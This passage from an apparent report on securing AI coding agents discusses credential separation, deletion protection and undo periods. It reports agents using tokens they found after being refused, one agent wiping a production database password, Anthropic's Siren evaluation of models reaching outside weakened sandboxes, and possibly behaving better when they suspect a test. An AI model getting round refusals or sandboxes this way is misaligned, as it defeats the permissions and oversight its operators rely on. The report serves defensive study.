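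The Anthropic figures in the previous section suggest that disabled permission checks are common, and knowing the danger doesn't necessarily stop people from disabling them. Willison (2025) quotes a developer who calls running agents without checks "dangerous and stupid" but enjoys giving coding agents more and more freedom to see how productive they can be. The developer gave one agent access to production systems on Google Cloud, and it wiped a database password and locked the network. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that a warning in a policy document won't change much if permission prompts remain as frequent.

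### When an agent treats a refusal as an obstacle

An agent with a task to finish may treat "access denied" like any other error and look for a way past it. Splitting the credentials produces more of these errors, so it gives the agent more occasions to look for a workaround. Abdelwahab writes that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. When the PocketOS agent met a credential mismatch, for example, it found another token.

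Anthropic tests for this by giving its models routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the evaluation had more than 1,800 scenarios and that Sonnet 5.5 did this in 5.1% of them.

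*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), a second evaluation that Anthropic published the same month, gives models tasks that something outside the sandbox would help them finish. It uses 26 types of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same ones. Nobody tells the model that it may leave the sandbox. Recent models reached outside it in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In just 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8%.

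The higher range also matters for a company that relies on separate credentials. An agent that only looks at a removal credential has done no damage, but it now holds that credential, so the safeguard fails the test set out at the start of this report.

### What the tests say about agents at work

The scenarios are designed to tempt the model, and Anthropic ran Siren without the safeguards in its released products. The percentages therefore don't predict how often an agent will take someone else's credential in ordinary work, but they are more useful for comparing models. Mythos 5 used outside material about twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2, so a company that keeps an older model to save money may be taking a larger risk than it realises.

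Even a low rate adds up if the agent is tempted repeatedly. Suppose an agent gets stuck ten times a year with an engineer's key within reach, and takes the key 3.1% of the time. The chance that it takes the key at least once that year is 1 − 0.969¹⁰, or about 27%. At a rate of 39%, the chance is over 99%. The real rates could be much lower, but if the key is removed, nobody has to guess what they are.

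Measured rates are much lower in actual use. Anthropic reports certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. At that rate, an agent that produces 1,000 responses a week would take such an action at most about five times a year. This figure can't be compared directly with 3.1%, because a single test scenario can involve many responses and most ordinary responses give the agent no reason to take such an action. Monitoring can also miss some cases. Anthropic also reports in the same document that these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task. This is encouraging, because an agent trying to finish its task may well use a legitimate route if it has one.

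A model might also behave differently when it suspects a test. O'Rahilly told Wired, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. If that holds generally, the test rates are too high. But O'Rahilly is an Anthropic researcher talking about Anthropic's models, and a company using another developer's model has no reason to assume the same.

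### Keeping other credentials out of reach

The most reliable countermeasure is to keep every secret that the agent doesn't need out of the files it can read. This works regardless of which model the agent uses, what someone has planted in its documents, or how persistently it tries to finish its task. A company that runs its agent in a container, as recommended earlier, should also check for copies of secrets in places such as chat messages, support tickets and old scripts.

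Some services now avoid storing tokens on the computer. Railway, for example, lets a user connect an agent through a server by logging in with a browser and choosing which projects the agent may reach. The tokens are short-lived. An agent that also has a command line can still use any other token it finds, as happened at PocketOS, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

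People should have as little reason as possible to share the credential that removes safeguards. If two engineers each have their own, protected by a hardware key, neither needs to borrow the other's, and the key can't be copied into a chat. The logs then record which engineer turned the safeguard off.

### Telling the agent how to ask

An agent that receives only an "access denied" message has to choose for itself what to do next. If the company has built its own service for changing databases, that service could return a more useful response.

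```
Refused: agents can't turn off deletion protection on production databases.
To ask for it, run: request-removal --database orders --reason "<why>"
An engineer usually answers within 30 minutes. Continue with other work.
If nothing else is left to do, stop and report what you need.
```

When the refusal comes from AWS or PostgreSQL, the company can put the same information in the agent's standing instructions.

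Siren provides some evidence that this helps. Anthropic gave models a tool for reporting a weakness in the sandbox, as an alternative to exploiting it or abandoning the task. According to Faisal, this cut the share of scenarios in which models reached outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. Models also reached outside 68% to 96% less often when Anthropic described the sandbox and listed six rules, including one to stop and speak up if a task called for something the model didn't have.

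The wording of the task also affected the rate. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed it by at most six points. The rate fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models when Anthropic removed statements that put the model in charge of its machine, or orders to search exhaustively and list everything it had looked at. A company should therefore check its own instructions for phrases like "you have full control of this server", which someone may have added to stop the agent asking questions.

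With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode's checks on each action combined, models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7% of scenarios. Every sandbox in the tests had a hole, so the results can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules do more than any technical barrier. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports Anthropic's caution that these measures don't replace configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws. Instructions can reduce how often an agent tries to get past a refusal but, as the Replit case showed, the company still needs permissions that stop it when it does try.

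### Answering quickly and letting exceptions lapse

Fast approval matters because the requester bears the burden of waiting, while the benefit goes to the company as a whole. If Beautement and colleagues are right about how people weigh the two, cutting the wait from a day to half an hour should do more than another reminder about policy. The company can set a target response time, name a deputy, and show the requester who has the request and when to expect a reply. It should apply the same target to refusals, because requesters who hear nothing may assume that nobody cares. An answer within ten minutes, such as "no, because the shop still uses this database", lets them plan around the refusal.

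Quick answers also make it easier to refuse standing exceptions. When the company grants one, it should set an end date then, because nobody will have a pressing reason to remove it later. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity and its small everyday role permanent, and adding extra permissions only for the duration of one job. It also recommends a new approval whenever the agent's work changes materially, which would have caught the read-only agent that began making repairs.

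The same applies to deletion protection. If an engineer turns it off for a two-hour migration, a scheduled job can turn it back on after three hours. If the migration overruns, the engineer has to extend the window, which takes a minute. Without the job, forgetting to turn protection back on has no immediate effect, so the database could stay unprotected until the next mistake.

### Counting the workarounds

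Approval records can't reveal a workaround, because its purpose is to avoid making a request. A company that sees removal requests fall from 30 a year to 10 might conclude that people need fewer removals, when they have really found another route. It needs a separate count, and most of the data is already in its logs:

- production databases deleted or left unprotected without a matching approval
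- exceptions still active after their end date
- uses of the removal credential from a machine where an agent runs
- refused attempts by the agent, followed soon afterwards by the same change under another identity
- agent sessions run without prompts on machines that can reach production

The share of removals that bypassed the engineer is *w* / (*w* + *r*), where *w* is the number of workarounds found and *r* is the number of approved removals. With 10 workarounds and 30 approvals, that is a quarter. The true share may be higher, since the company finds only the kinds of workaround it looks for. In the break-even example, workarounds that halved the losses prevented by separation roughly doubled the break-even risk.

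How the company uses the count of workarounds matters as much as the count itself. The researchers in the Dutch hospitals used disguised observation, probably because nurses who knew what an observer was recording would have followed the procedure more closely. If engineers expect to get in trouble for every workaround, they will hide the next one better. Adams and Sasse found that security departments often spoke to users only to tell them off, and that the stricter rules that followed led to more circumvention.

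Koppel's list is a better model because it records causes alongside workarounds. If three engineers shared a removal credential in March because its holder was on holiday and had no deputy, the fix is a second credential. If someone ran an agent without permission prompts for a week because it asked permission for every test run, the fix is a rule that lets it run tests in its sandbox without asking. If the cause is that one person dislikes the rule they worked around, a conversation is more appropriate than a new procedure.

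### Undo first or separation first

People who build and run these systems disagree about where to put most effort. Abdelwahab argues for undo. Railway wants every action on its platform to be reversible, with the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible". It delays deletions for 48 hours and can batch a project's changes for the user to review before any take effect.

One reason for this approach is that many people now come to Railway through an agent, and their experience varies more widely than that of the users Railway was designed for. An undo period that is on by default protects customers who have configured nothing. The research on workarounds adds a reason that Abdelwahab doesn't give. Undo lets the work go ahead, so hardly anyone has a motive to avoid it.

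Microsoft starts with identity instead. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner and a role limited to its task, and requiring extra approval for deleting data, exporting it or changing privileges. AWS similarly advises giving agents separate roles. Undoing an agent's actions can't recall a customer list it has exported, and it helps less when the company can't tell what happened. Microsoft describes investigations that stall despite complete logs because nobody can establish whose authority the agent was using.

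Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Being able to undo an action reduces the damage, while requiring approval mainly makes a failure less likely. Anthropic says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. As agents get more access, more of their mistakes will happen without an approver seeing them, which is a reason to rely on undo for actions that can be reversed.

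The two camps agree more than their emphasis suggests. Abdelwahab also wants tokens that match the task, and Railway lets administrators restrict an environment so that other members can deploy to it but can't read its variables or logs. Microsoft tells companies to practise reversing an agent's changes as seriously as they test new features.

Separating the credentials and relying on undo overlap in the permission to end an undo period early. That permission belongs with the removal credential, even in a company that otherwise relies on undo.

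Most companies should rely on undo first wherever it works, and use separation to protect the undo mechanism and to cover actions that can't be reversed. In the break-even example, the agent could delete test databases freely if they could be restored for a week and only an engineer could shorten that period. That would remove most of the yearly requests, so the engineer could answer the rest faster.
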